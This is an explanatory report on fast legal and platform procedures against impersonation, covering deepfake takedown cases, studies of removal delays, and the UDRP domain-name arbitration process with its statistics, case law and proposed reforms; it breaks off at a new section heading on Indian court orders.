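# Fast dispute mechanisms for AI impersonation of people and organizations

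## What counts as impersonation, and what a fast dispute mechanism does

Impersonation means presenting content, an account, an address or a software agent as coming from a real person or organization that did not authorize it. Defamation, trademark, privacy and fraud law have long offered remedies, but most require an ordinary lawsuit, which can take months or years. Faster procedures have developed since the late 1990s: domain name arbitration, emergency court orders, and notice and takedown, in which a platform removes material after a complaint, without a court ruling. These procedures aim for a decision within hours, days or weeks. Lawmakers and platforms are now trying to apply them to digital replicas, which are realistic computer-generated imitations of a real person's face, body or voice, commonly called deepfakes.

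A procedure meant to be quick can take weeks. Full Fact's *How academics are being deepfaked on TikTok and Instagram to promote supplements* (2025) describes the case of David Taylor-Robinson, a professor of public health at the University of Liverpool. On 11 August 2025 a colleague emailed to ask whether he knew he was on TikTok, where he had no account. Someone had altered real footage of him speaking at a conference so that he appeared to explain "thermometer leg", a supposed symptom of menopause, and to recommend a probiotic. His university reported the videos, and TikTok replied that it had found no violations. After he and his children reported them again, TikTok agreed that the videos broke its rules and limited their visibility, but left them up. It banned the account only after Full Fact, a fact-checking organization, wrote to it on 24 September, when the most popular clip had more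 than 365,000 views. "It was a faff to get them taken down," Taylor-Robinson said in a press report held by the AI Incident Database. TikTok blamed a moderating error for the delay, which lasted six weeks even though nobody claimed that the videos were real.

### Four things an impersonator can hijack

An impersonator needs something that makes people mistake the fake for the original. It can be an address (the domain name or account handle where people expect to find someone), a likeness (a face or voice), or a name or brand, with its logo and house style. It can also be a conversation, in which a caller, chat window or AI agent (software built on an AI model that converses or acts on someone's behalf) claims to be someone and responds to what people say.

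One fake can combine several of these forms. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a Facebook video appeared to show the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. The account was named RTÉ News AI, after the national broadcaster, and the video copied the look of an RTÉ bulletin. It used the faces and voices of Connolly, a newsreader and a political correspondent, who then announced that the vote was off and that Connolly's rival would win automatically. According to The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025), the video was live for almost 12 hours and drew nearly 30,000 views before Meta, which owns Facebook, removed the account. Meta acted after a newspaper contacted it. Similar videos stayed on YouTube for a time afterward, according to RTÉ's *AI-generated deepfake videos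 target presidential election*.

The distinction matters because each kind of impersonation falls under different laws, and different people have the power to undo it. Registrars, which sell and administer domain names, can transfer or suspend an address. A broadcaster can usually invoke trademark rights in its name. A candidate's claim to her own face is much less certain. Law Society of Ireland's *Connolly deepfake ‘highlights gap in law’* (2025) reported an intellectual-property expert's warning that Irish law left people poorly protected against misleading fakes. The broadcaster impersonated in the Connolly video therefore probably had a stronger legal claim than the candidate whose words the video invented.

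A hijacked conversation is the hardest of the four to deal with by complaint, since a phone call leaves no page or post to remove. Victims also lose a great deal of money this way. According to June 2026 figures from the FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, people reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 figure. Impostors posing as businesses took nearly $1 billion of that, and impostors posing as government agencies took about $920 million. Some of the costliest schemes start with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name, and then persuade the victim to move money to "protect" it. The total covers every technique and every channel, from text messages to search results, so it does not measure AI fraud. It also counts only reported losses. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* explains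 that the agency draws on nearly 180 data sources and still regards reported fraud as a fraction of the real amount.

### Why an ordinary lawsuit fits badly

A lawsuit needs a defendant, and impersonators can rarely be identified. Full Fact followed links on the account that carried the fake professor to a US supplements company, Wellness Nest, which pays outsiders for sales they bring in. The company said it had nothing to do with the accounts posting deepfakes, and nobody established who ran them. *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) describes a network of at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that puts the faces of real influencers, some of them Canadian, on videos about the trade war between the United States and Canada. The network had posted 3,201 videos since 7 August 2026, with 22.1 million views, and its operators are almost certainly outside North America. An influencer who wanted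 to sue would first have to find out who the operators are and which country they are in.

Cost is the next obstacle. Taylor-Robinson lost no money that he could claim back. He suffered irritation and a risk to his reputation, and a court case would be an expensive way to repair either. Public enforcement does not fill the gap. Since 2024 the FTC has been able to sue people who impersonate businesses and government agencies under a dedicated rule. Its dozen actions under that rule have won over $70 million for consumers, about 2 percent of the losses reported in 2025 alone.

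A victim could instead sue the platform, which can be found and can pay damages, but in the United States the law mostly prevents this. *Kodak to Deepfakes* (Goodyear, 2026) explains that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act frees platforms from liability for most wrongs their users commit, including defamation. Intellectual property claims are an exception, but the person in a photograph seldom owns its copyright, which usually belongs to the photographer, and very few people have a trademark in their own appearance. Goodyear, a law professor, argues for reviving the right of publicity, a claim against someone who uses another's identity for advantage without consent. American courts disagree on whether that claim counts as intellectual property, and therefore on whether Section 230 blocks it.

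The exception explains much about which fast procedures exist. A platform that could owe damages for its users' copyright infringement has a strong reason to accept a safe harbor, which frees it from liability if it follows a set removal procedure. Where Section 230 already protects the platform unconditionally, it lacks that incentive, and a victim depends on the platform's own rules or a new statute.

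### How quickly a post collects its views

Even a victim with a named defendant and a good claim would usually win too late, because posts spread quickly. In *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023) tracked the newly public view counts of about 5,000 tweets in January 2023, reading each count 1,000 times over eleven hours and once more after 24 hours. The median tweet took 79.5 minutes to reach half of its 24-hour total. In a companion sample, views per second peaked on average 72 seconds after posting.

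The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images, which is about 36 times that half-life. A domain name case under the UDRP (the arbitration-like policy that binds holders of .com and most other generic names) takes roughly 60 days, or about 1,100 times the half-life. In both cases, the typical post has reached most of its audience before the process ends.

The typical post gets few views, though. Tweets in the main sample had a median of seven after half an hour. Pfeffer and colleagues say that about 95 percent of tweets gain no relevant number of views after the first day, but their own table includes gains that could arguably count as relevant: 28.6 percent of tweets added between a tenth and a half to their count over the next two days, and 5.5 percent added more than half. They also set aside the few posts that take off late. An impersonation that sells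 something can keep finding viewers for weeks if a recommendation system keeps showing it, so removing it on the second day, or even the twentieth, still prevents harm.

In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) estimated how long illegal posts stayed up, using removal records that platforms filed with the European Union for 2024. They counted only material that the platforms had classed as illegal. The expected delay was about 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube. They then simulated how illegal posts spread through a network of about 10,000 accounts at different removal speeds. An average delay under nine hours prevented 95 percent or more of the spread. An average delay of one day cut reach and impressions by only about 60 percent, and beyond 46 days removal made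 no useful difference. The simulation treats illegal posts as no more attractive than others, so it underestimates the harm from delay if fakes are more engaging than ordinary posts. The delay estimates also rely on the platforms' own records, and platforms class more than 99 percent of what they remove as a breach of their own rules rather than as illegal, so the sample is small and perhaps unrepresentative.

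Most of the delay seems to come before anybody complains. Truong and colleagues point out that platforms report a median response of under 24 hours after a notice, so the material must go undetected for a large part of those weeks and months. Taylor-Robinson, for example, did not know about his double until a colleague happened to see it. A legal deadline starts with the complaint, so it cannot shorten the delay before that.

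### The eight parts of a fast mechanism

Fast procedures differ a great deal in their details, but one can describe all of them by the same eight parts.

| Part | What it settles | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ground of complaint | The wrong that the complainant must allege | Breach of a platform's rules; infringement of a copyright or trademark; misuse of a face or voice |
| Decision-maker | Who rules on the complaint | Platform staff or software; a private arbitrator; a judge |
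| Deadline | The time from complaint to action | Hours to about two months; sometimes no limit |
| Proof | What the complainant must show | A signed statement; evidence of rights; evidence of bad faith |
| Remedy | What happens to the fake | Less visibility; removal; an account ban; suspension or transfer of a domain name |
| Reply | How the accused can answer | No reply; a counter-notice, which can lead to restoration; a written defense; an appeal |
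| Penalty for false complaints | What an abusive complainant risks | Nothing; a public finding of bad faith; damages |
| Source of power | Why anyone has to comply | Contract; statute; court order |

The parts depend on one another. A decision-maker with 48 hours cannot weigh much evidence, so a short deadline lowers the standard of proof and postpones the accused's reply until after the removal. With less checking beforehand, the penalty for lying matters more as a deterrent. The mechanism's reach depends on the source of its power. A contract binds only those who signed it, and a statute or court order is hard to enforce in another country.

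The ground of complaint probably affects who gets help more than the deadline does, and Ireland's 2025 election offers a rough test. The large platforms have signed a European code on disinformation, under which they run a special reporting channel at election time. In *Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?*, O'Brien and Culloty (2026) describe how their monitoring group used it. The group reported breaches of a platform's own terms, and the platform decided whether to act, with no obligation to do so. Platforms acted on half of the 177 items the group flagged, generally within 24 hours, and TikTok took six hours on average. That speed was tolerable, though many items stayed up for days. Platforms removed or geographically blocked all 49 items that were illegal under Irish election rules, but acted on only half of the 26 AI-generated items and 13 of the 85 flagged as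 election disinformation. The same people decided these complaints through the same channel, and the results depended on how clearly a rule covered the item. Illegal pictures of ballots are also easy to recognize, which must account for some of the gap.

### Fakes left up and lawful posts taken down

Every fast dispute mechanism leaves some fakes up and removes some material that its author had a right to post, such as parody, news reporting that shows a fake to expose it, or a genuine recording that its subject would like to disown.

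A Scottish councillor's case shows the first mistake and how long its correction can take. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a video, apparently made with AI, in which the councillor makes an inflammatory remark about refugees and rape. Meta left it up. According to *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (Oversight Board, 2026), Meta reasoned that its rule against unwanted manipulated imagery protects private adults but not adult public figures, and that the video seemed to aim at comedy and so was unlikely to deceive the public on an important matter. A user appealed to the Oversight Board, the outside body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. The Board ordered Meta to remove the video ten months after it was posted, as Constantin (2026) reported on 17 September 2026 in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*. The Board based its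 order on hate speech against refugees (Oversight Board, 2026), so the decision does not establish that a politician can have a video removed because it shows her saying something she did not say.

The second mistake, wrongful removal, is harder to count because few people investigate posts that have vanished. Truong and colleagues cite figures from the Future of Free Speech project, which followed comments on Facebook and YouTube in Germany, France and Sweden for two weeks in 2023. Of the comments that disappeared, between 87.5 and 99.7 percent were legal. These figures overstate wrongful removal, perhaps greatly, because people delete their own comments and platforms may enforce rules stricter than the law. They still suggest that most comments that disappear are lawful. France's Constitutional Council had the same concern in 2020, when it struck down a law that gave platforms 24 hours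 to remove obviously illegal content. The deadline left no time for a judge to decide whether the content was illegal.

With a given amount of evidence, a procedure can leave up fewer fakes only by wrongly removing more lawful posts, and vice versa. Requiring less proof and setting shorter deadlines catches more fakes but also more parodies. Better evidence reduces both mistakes but takes time to gather. A counter-notice helps the accused, and Goodyear considers it an advantage of the copyright and trademark procedures that the platform hears from people before silencing them. But the benefit is limited because the view-decay figures apply to lawful posts too. A satirical video restored two weeks after a wrongful removal returns to an audience that has mostly moved on, and one about an election is no longer timely if it is restored after the vote.

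Truong and colleagues suggest that platforms remove obvious cases at once and reduce the visibility of doubtful ones until somebody has assessed them properly. TikTok did something similar when it stopped recommending the fake Taylor-Robinson videos. But it set no date for a final decision, and the videos stayed up until a fact-checker wrote in.

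## Domain names: arbitration under the UDRP

Anyone who registers a .com address agrees to arbitration over it, usually without noticing. ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates the domain name system, approved the Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy (UDRP) in October 1999, and registrars must include it in their customer contracts. ICANN's *Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy* (2026) therefore uses "we" for the registrar and "you" for the customer. If a trademark owner complains about a name, the customer has to answer before an outside panel, and the registrar carries out the panel's order. Because this duty comes from the contract, the order takes effect even when the complainant, the customer and the registrar are in three different countries.

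The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, designed the policy to deal with cybersquatting, the registration and use of a domain name in bad faith to exploit someone else's trademark. WIPO is also the largest of the five organizations, called providers, that administer the cases. The complainant chooses a provider, which checks the complaint, notifies the registrant and appoints one or three panelists. The panelists, many of them trademark lawyers, decide the dispute on the written papers.

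### A complaint from filing to transfer

A complainant has to prove all of the following:

- The domain name is identical or confusingly similar to a trademark in which the complainant has rights.
- The registrant has no rights or legitimate interests in the name.
- The registrant registered the name in bad faith and is using it in bad faith.

The panel decides whether each point is more likely true than not, a standard called the balance of probabilities. The policy gives examples of bad faith, such as acquiring a name to sell it to the trademark owner for far more than it cost, or attracting visitors for profit by creating confusion with the mark. A registrant can answer that they were already running a genuine business under the name before they heard of the dispute, that people commonly know them by it, or that they use it fairly and without commercial gain.

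WIPO's *Nara Aziza Smith v. Vanessa Clarke* (2025) records each step of a contested case. Nara Smith is a model and influencer with 11.9 million followers on TikTok. In March 2024 someone registered narasmith.com through the registrar NameCheap, using a privacy service that kept their name out of the public record. The site was titled "Nara Smith Organicas Skincare" and showed a photograph of a skin care product.

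| Date in 2025 | Days since filing | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May | 0 | Smith files the complaint with WIPO |
| 8 May | 1 | WIPO asks the registrar who holds the name |
| 9 May | 2 | The registrar supplies the registrant's name, and Smith amends the complaint |
| 12 May | 5 | WIPO notifies the registrant, which starts the 20-day period for a response |
| 30 May | 23 | The registrant, Vanessa Clarke, files a response |
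| 16 June | 40 | WIPO appoints the panelist, David Bernstein |
| 30 June | 54 | Bernstein orders the transfer of the name |

The registrar disclosed the registrant's hidden name within two days, whereas an ordinary litigant might need a court order to get it. Registrants can supply false details, but that matters less under the UDRP than in a lawsuit. The panel's order applies to the domain name, so a complainant can win even if the registrant never takes part and nobody knows who they are.

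Clarke did appear. She said that she had founded a small skincare brand, that its site disclaimed any link with an influencer called Nara Aziza Smith, and that a cancer diagnosis had delayed the launch. Bernstein found that Smith had unregistered trademark rights in her name because she used it commercially to identify her services and had worked with brands such as Prada and Le Creuset. He concluded that the skincare business was a pretext. It had 51 Instagram followers, no goods for sale and no documents showing preparations to sell them. A photograph showed its product in an acacia bowl like the one Smith uses in her videos. Clarke had also asked $75,999 for the domain name and later refused to go below $15,000, and Bernstein treated both figures as evidence of bad faith. The disclaimer counted against her because it proved that she knew about Smith.

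A registrar waits ten business days after it learns of a decision before carrying it out. According to WIPO's overview of how panels have read the policy, the registrant can block the transfer in that time by suing the complainant. When filing, the complainant agrees to the jurisdiction of a particular court, generally one where the registrar has its main office or where the registrant has an address. If the registrar receives proof of the lawsuit in time, it leaves the name alone until the parties settle or the court resolves the case. Including the ten business days, a complaint like Smith's takes close to ten weeks to produce a transfer. The registrar locks the name in the meantime so that nobody can move it elsewhere, but the lock does not take the website offline, so an impersonator can keep using the address until the process ends.

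A panel can order only cancellation or transfer of the domain name, not damages or costs. Complainants rarely want cancellation, because the name goes back on sale and the same impersonator could buy it again. They usually ask for transfer instead and pay the renewal fee every year so that no one else can register the name.

Under WIPO's fee schedule, a complaint about one to five names costs $1,500 with one panelist, who receives $1,000 of that, or $4,000 with three. *WIPO doubles the speed of UDRP cases* (Murphy, 2026) reports that a case usually takes about 60 days and that a faster track, introduced in March 2026, takes about one month and costs $4,000. The faster track is limited to cases with one panelist and up to five names held by one registrant, and it depends on registrars answering promptly. Under WIPO's notice, a registrant who has filed a response can also pay $2,500 to speed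 up the rest of the case. One month is probably close to the minimum under the present rules, because the registrant has 20 days to respond and can get four more on request (GigaLaw, *Beware of Extra Fees in UDRP Proceedings*), which leaves about a week to appoint a panelist and write a decision.

### Suspension without transfer: the URS

ICANN created a second procedure, Uniform Rapid Suspension (URS), for the hundreds of newer endings such as .shop and .club. It is faster and cheaper than the UDRP, but the complainant has to prove the case by clear and convincing evidence and wins only a temporary suspension. The name stops working for a limited time but stays with its registrant.

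Few brand owners have adopted the URS, though suspension might seem enough for someone who only wants a fake site offline. WIPO and ICA's *Final Report of the WIPO-ICA UDRP Review Project Team* (2025) gives several reasons: the URS does not apply to .com and other older domain endings, the complainant must keep monitoring the suspended name, and the appeal rules are complicated. The Internet Commerce Association (ICA) represents domain name investors, who tend to be the targets of complaints. Its members and trademark owners disagree about much, so their agreement on the URS is fairly strong evidence that its design has failed to attract users.

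Some panelists and commentators hold that the UDRP exists only for clear cases, and that a panel should reject any complaint that could go either way and leave it to the courts. Bernstein rejected this view in the Nara Smith decision, writing that clear evidence is the test for the URS and that nothing in the UDRP requires it. A panel that turned away close cases would reward registrants for making the facts look complicated. The opposing view also has some merit. A UDRP panel works from documents, with no cross-examination and no power to make either side disclose anything, and its decision can transfer a valuable name. Bernstein partly accepts this, writing that a panel's task gets harder as the trademark infringement question gets more complicated.

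### How many cases, and who wins

WIPO handled 6,282 domain name cases in 2025, its highest total ever, but the number has barely changed since 2023. Domain Name Wire, a trade news site, gives 6,192 for 2023 and 6,168 for 2024. It also cites the database UDRP.tools, which counted 8,244 decisions in 2024 and 8,236 in 2025 at WIPO and Forum, the second-largest provider. Across all five providers, decisions fell very slightly in 2025, according to GigaLaw's *Domain Name Disputes Rise and Fall in 2025* (2026). WIPO's total covers filings, including those under the separate policies of many country endings, while GigaLaw's covers only UDRP decisions, which come about two months after filing.

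The number of UDRP decisions is growing again in 2026. GigaLaw (2026) found that the numbers of decisions and of domain names in them were both more than 11 percent higher in the second quarter than in the same quarter of 2025. WIPO, which issued 56.5 percent of the decisions, was on course for another record year.

Complainants won about 94 percent of the cases that WIPO panels decided in 2025. Of all that year's cases, 15 percent settled before a decision, panels denied 5 percent, and the rest ended in transfer or cancellation. WIPO and ICA attribute the high success rate to the disputes themselves, since most registrants have no defense and do not offer one. The $1,500 fee probably helps by deterring hopeless complaints. But panels that favored trademark owners would also produce a high success rate, so the rate alone does not show whether panels are biased.

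The totals are small compared with the amount of impersonation online. UDRP decisions covered 13,739 domain names in 2025, down from 16,909 in 2024. GigaLaw attributes the drop partly to a few very large cases in 2024, and also mentions that registrars now reveal less about who holds a name. A complainant can include many names in one complaint only if the same person holds them all, which is harder to show when the records are private. Recovering a name costs the victim at least $1,500 in fees, and the impersonator can register another for a few dollars.

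### Fraud by email and fake celebrity sites

Famous people with a business built on their name are well placed to use the UDRP. WIPO lists Snoop Dogg (case D2025-3784) and Alexandra Cooper (D2025-2944), who hosts the podcast "Call Her Daddy", among the celebrities who recovered domain names in 2025. In another case that year, Snoop Dogg argued that SNOOP DOGG is a trademark referring only to him, citing a panel decision from 2024 (WIPO, 2025). The disputed address had led to a site advertising beats by a "Grammy Nominated Multi-Platinum Selling Producer". His three complaints in two years suggest that the remedy can remove individual addresses but can't stop the next person from registering a new one. Earlier wins do make later complaints easier to argue, because he can point to panels that have already accepted his rights.

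The costliest impersonation on WIPO's list may have made little or no use of a website. In D2025-3149, the registrant's use of a domain name nearly diverted $800,000 to a fraudulent bank account. In D2025-3338, a registrant obtained an email addressed to the complainant and continued the exchange from a lookalike address, posing as an employee. Unlike phone calls, these hijacked conversations depend on an address that can be taken away through an established procedure, so a complaint works to some extent.

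Payment fraud succeeds or fails within days, so even the one-month track will not decide a case before the victim's money has gone. Somebody at the company or the bank has to notice the first attempt. Transferring the domain then stops the fraudster from writing to other customers from the same address, which helps if the fraudster repeatedly uses the same name but much less if they use each name once.

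The UDRP generally covers only the part of an address that someone registers, such as "example" in example.com. A fraudster who owns example.com can create acme.example.com without registering anything else, and the owner of the Acme trademark usually cannot use the UDRP against it. WIPO and ICA want ICANN to study whether businesses that sell or license such third-level names could be required to include the UDRP in their contracts.

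### When a personal name counts as a trademark

People who don't do business under their own names do much worse. The policy protects trademarks, and panels soon had to decide whether a person's name could be one. In May 2000 the actress Julia Roberts won juliaroberts.com (D2000-0210) from a man who had registered the names of other film stars and put hers up for auction on eBay. She had no registered trademark, but the panel held that the public associated the name with her strongly enough to give her rights in it. Two months later the musician Sting lost his complaint over sting.com (D2000-0596). The panel accepted that he was world famous under that name, but held that fame alone did not make it a trademark, especially when "sting" is also an ordinary English word.

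Panels have since settled on a test that follows from both decisions. A registered trademark in a personal name is enough to bring a complaint. Without one, the complainant has to show that the name identifies the source of particular goods or services in commerce. WIPO's overview says that a famous businessperson or political leader who has not used the name in this way will probably fail, as will someone who relies on having written an article or given a speech. Even a website that plainly targets the person may not make up for the missing evidence.

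The overview lists 26 decisions on personal names, of which 18 ended in a transfer. WIPO picked them as illustrations, so the proportion is a poor guide to a complainant's chances, but the list does show who tends to fail. Tom Cruise, Jim Carrey, Taylor Swift's rights company and the education campaigner Malala Yousafzai won. The eight failed complaints include those brought by a Senate campaign, members of the Mittal and Birla business families, the estate of the property developer Sheldon Solow, and Meg Whitman, the former chief executive of eBay, who sought megwhitmanforgovernor.com.

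Fame in entertainment does not guarantee success either. DomainGang (2025), a trade blog, reports that JaQuel Knight lost a complaint over jaquelknight.com, which someone else had bought after the registration expired. He had a pending trademark application for "Star Power by JaQuel Knight". The panel agreed that he was a public figure but found too little evidence that his name identified goods or services, so it never considered whether the new owner had acted in bad faith. Nara Smith had no registered trademark either, but she won the same year. She filed evidence of her followers and brand partnerships, and Clarke did not dispute it.

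A private person therefore has almost no protection. If the people who faked Professor David Taylor-Robinson's menopause advice had registered his full name as a .com address and sold their probiotic there, he would probably lose a complaint. He is known for research and lectures, the kinds of activity that WIPO's overview calls insufficient to establish trademark rights. His university could complain only if the address contained its name. Catherine Connolly, the Irish presidential candidate, would face much the same problem as Meg Whitman.

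To decide whether a complainant can bring a case, a panel compares the text of the domain name with the complainant's trademark and mostly disregards the contents of the site. Even a perfect fake of a person's face or voice therefore gives that person no UDRP claim if the site's address is unrelated to their trademark. If the address contains the trademark, the fake would be strong evidence of bad faith.

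### Reverse domain name hijacking

Complainants can also misuse the UDRP to take a domain name from its rightful holder. A company that cannot afford the name it wants, or resents the asking price, may file a complaint hoping that the holder does not reply. If the panel concludes that the complainant acted in bad faith, it can find reverse domain name hijacking.

These findings have become more common. Domain Name Wire (2025), citing UDRP.tools, reports 86 at WIPO and Forum in 2025, up from 56 in 2024, 50 in 2023 and 47 in 2022. That is still about one percent of decisions. GigaLaw, which covers all five providers, reports 1.3 percent for the second quarter of 2025 and 1.2 percent for the third.

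The rise could mean that there are more abusive complaints or that panels look harder for them. Domain Name Wire suggests both. Good names have become expensive, which tempts companies to try the UDRP when they cannot buy one, and ICA has been teaching panelists to take hijacking seriously. UDRP.tools counted 122 cases in which panels considered hijacking in 2024 and more than 200 in 2025. Panels found hijacking in 46 percent of those cases in 2024 and in no more than 43 percent in 2025. If panels had only become more alert, they would probably have considered weaker cases and the share would have fallen further, so some of the increase likely comes from more abusive complaints.

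The company DrivenData filed a complaint over drivendata.com, which Alon Orlitsky had held since 2000. DomainGang's *DrivenData.com complaint backfires with Reverse Domain Name Hijacking finding* reports that a three-member panel rejected the company's speculation that the name had changed hands and found that Orlitsky had a credible reason for keeping it. The panelists added that they would have ordered DrivenData to pay his legal costs if the rules had allowed it.

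Under the UDRP rules, a panel that finds reverse domain name hijacking, the bad-faith use of a complaint to take a name from its holder, cannot impose a fine or award costs. GigaLaw's *Domain Dispute Digest* (2025) describes the effect of such a finding as public shaming. That may deter a company with a reputation to protect, but it is unlikely to deter a fraudster, and some complainants are fraudsters. In a dispute over ks.com, a valuable two-letter name, both sides claimed to be the original registrant and the owner of the same trademark. Internet Commerce Association's *‘Outright Lies, False Identity, and False Evidence’ Employed in Reverse Hijacking Attempt* describes a complainant who used the same company name as the holder. The complainant was the impersonator and tried to use the UDRP to steal the name. Internet Commerce Association reports that the complainants in another 2025 case,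 over chafezero.com, relied on a forged trademark.

Both attempts failed, and in the ks.com case the registrant responded with its own account. A forgery is more likely to succeed when the domain holder does not respond, because the panel then sees only the complainant's documents. Nobody has measured how often that happens.

### Pleadings written with AI

Anyone can now use AI to produce a professional-looking complaint or response, and panels have begun to receive filings that cite invented precedents. *From AI-Generated Complaints to Hallucinated Precedents and AI-Generated Evidence* (Meuwissen, 2026) collects the WIPO decisions on the subject. In D2025-4174, over upscaleavenues.com, the complainant cited several UDRP decisions that do not exist and others that do not support its point. The panelist called AI use "the most charitable interpretation", denied the complaint and made a finding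 of reverse domain name hijacking. In D2025-4081, a complainant misused WIPO's overview and misquoted its own exhibits. Bernstein, who also decided that case, could not tell whether the cause was an AI error, carelessness or an attempt to mislead, and found all three equally troubling.

These errors are easy to catch because a panelist can quickly look up a citation in WIPO's searchable database of decisions. Invented facts are harder to catch. In D2025-2916, where the suspect document was a response, the panelist warned that a language model can produce something resembling a lawyer's work while making up details to suit its instructions. The panelist thought such a document was unlikely to inspire confidence unless the panel could see the prompt and be satisfied that someone had checked the output. WIPO's latest overview has taken up this idea, and attaching the prompts and results may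 affect how far a panel believes a party that used AI.

Meuwissen, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, reads the decisions as showing that the use of AI does not in itself matter to panels. They look at whether a statement is accurate and supported by evidence. One panel gave weight to a ChatGPT answer about the history of the word "payshap" because the complainant had supplied the exact prompt and limited the search by place and date. Other panels have refused to accept AI as an excuse. In D2025-0217, a tool had automatically built the registrant's website after the domain name was bought, and the panel still held the registrant responsible for its content.

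The bigger difficulty may be false evidence of a genuine business. A registrant can defeat a complaint by showing real preparations to trade under a name, and AI has made such preparations easy to fake. In D2025-4065 a registrant filed two elaborate business plans but no evidence of financing, marketing or technical work, and the panel did not believe the plans. In D2025-2612 the registrant had a thin website with invented contact details and articles credited to people who did not exist. The panel found no genuine business but denied the complaint on other grounds. Panels have responded by demanding evidence that is harder to fake, such as records of spending. That standard is harder to meet for an honest beginner who has a real plan but no such records.

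Many registrants never respond to complaints, perhaps because a lawyer costs more than the name is worth. Meuwissen expects AI drafting to help more of them take part. Domain Name Wire warns that chatbots could also lead complainants without lawyers to file hopeless cases. Both are probably happening, so panelists will have more to read and check for the same $1,000.

### Is the procedure fair?

The UDRP's defenders can point to a long record. WIPO and ICA count almost 80,000 cases at WIPO alone, in which trademark owners recovered more than 100,000 names and registrants defeated about 7,000 complaints. In some 500 of those defeats, the panel criticized the complainant or its lawyers for abusing the process. Nearly 100 country-code domains use the UDRP or a version of it. Registrars like the policy because they can leave trademark disputes to others. The usual alternative is a lawsuit in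 one or more foreign countries, which would cost more than most names are worth. Domain investors also benefit from the policy's defenses, which have helped make a resale market possible.

Critics question how much protection a registrant gets before losing a name. Zalnieriute (2020), in *Reinvigorating Human Rights in Internet Governance*, treats losing a domain name as a loss of property that requires due process under international human rights standards. She objects that registrants may not receive effective notice, have little time to respond, and cannot appeal internally, and that no uniform standards govern how providers accredit and select panelists. The policy also doesn't specify which country's law applies. She thinks this could lead to forum-selling, in which a tribunal makes itself attractive to the people who choose it, who under the UDRP are the complainants.

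WIPO and ICA accept much of the criticism in practice. They report that some registrants ignore the provider's email notice because they have never heard of the provider, and that internet users have learned not to open attachments from strangers. Paper copies often go to a wrong address. They also concede that appeal to the courts is a weak safeguard, since the law in some countries may give the loser no way to bring the dispute before a judge. Very few cases go to court even in the United States, where the loser can clearly sue.

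Nominet, which runs the United Kingdom's .uk domain, lets losing parties appeal internally. In 2024 they appealed four of 237 decisions. The low number may mean that most losers had no real argument, which is some evidence that most domain decisions are right, although registrants who never learned of a case would not appeal either. Nominet also believes that the possibility of an appeal makes panelists more careful.

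Few cases involve free speech, but those that do are hard to decide. The policy protects noncommercial fair use, and a critic may use a company's name in an address that makes the criticism obvious. The Internet Commerce Association reports that the panel in the ausfail.com case thought the word "fail" was unlikely to suggest a link with the complainant. When the critic's address is identical to the trademark, most panels order a transfer, reasoning that visitors will expect the company's own site. The WIPO-ICA group could not agree on whether the policy's wording on this point needs to change.

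### What WIPO and ICA propose

WIPO and ICA assembled a team of 16 practitioners, heard from other specialists, considered public comments, and published the conclusions in December 2025. The team included panelists, lawyers for complainants and for respondents, a domain investor and a brand owner. Academics and noncommercial users gave evidence but were not members. The team's experience gives the proposals practical authority, but most members work in the UDRP system, which biases the proposals toward keeping it.

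The team agreed unanimously on several modest changes. Registrars would notify their own customers of any complaint, because people are more likely to trust an email from a company they already pay. A complainant could withdraw only with the registrant's consent, so that the registrant could insist on a ruling. ICANN would consider using registration fees to reduce the cost for small businesses and charities. One cent per registration or renewal would raise about $2 million a year, enough to pay WIPO's basic fee in roughly 1,300 cases.

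The team also wants several larger changes but has not settled the details:

- **An internal appeal.** Members disagreed about whether a ruling on appeal should bind later panels.
- **Permanent cancellation.** A cancelled name would stay off the market, so the trademark owner would no longer have to pay to keep it. Someone with a legitimate claim could ask for its release.
- **Names that turn bad later.** Complainants must now prove bad faith both at registration and in use. This leaves out, for example, a web contractor who registered a client's name with permission and kept it after the contract ended. The team would relax the rule for limited situations of this kind.
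- **A faster procedure.** Options include short decisions when nobody responds, a fast track for trademarks that cybersquatters target repeatedly, and a special route for urgent fraud.

The faster procedure would matter most for impersonation. Under one option, if the registrant did not respond, the provider would suspend the name without appointing a panel, and would lift the suspension if a response came later. A panel would sit only if the trademark owner wanted the name itself. WIPO proposed something similar in 2009, modeled partly on American copyright takedowns. Most registrants do not respond, so most fakes would go offline without the expense of a ruling. But registrants who missed the email would lose their sites before anyone had looked at the evidence, so the proposed notice from registrars is almost essential.

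The team recommended no new penalty for hijacking. It rejected making the loser pay, although both trademark owners and wrongly accused registrants like the idea in principle. A panel cannot collect money, so the winner would have to pursue payment in a national court or the system would need deposits from every registrant. In practice, only complainants would be likely to pay, because a cybersquatter with a false address would ignore the bill. These are sound reasons not to charge registrants, but weaker reasons to spare abusive complainants, who have already paid the provider a fee and could leave a deposit with it. The team's WIPO and ICA summary table nonetheless lists the subject among those that should stay as they are.

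The team left the protection of personal names as such to ICANN's policy council. The team noted interest in extending the UDRP to other rights and in using it as a model for trademark disputes on social media, but made no proposal.

ICANN must act before any of the changes to the policy can happen, and it is slow. It finished reviewing the URS and related measures in 2020, after more than four years, and had not fully carried out the results five years later. The review of the UDRP comes next. Corwin (2026), a lawyer with long experience of ICANN policy, wrote shortly before ICANN's 2026 meeting in Seville that the council had not begun to revise the charter for the review and had set no firm date. Corwin finds the WIPO-ICA proposals useful but objects to treating them as a blueprint, because they came from outside the process that gives ICANN's policies their legitimacy. WIPO could introduce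 its one-month track in the meantime because the track needed only a new price and a willing panelist.

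## Passing off and Indian court orders against unnamed impersonators

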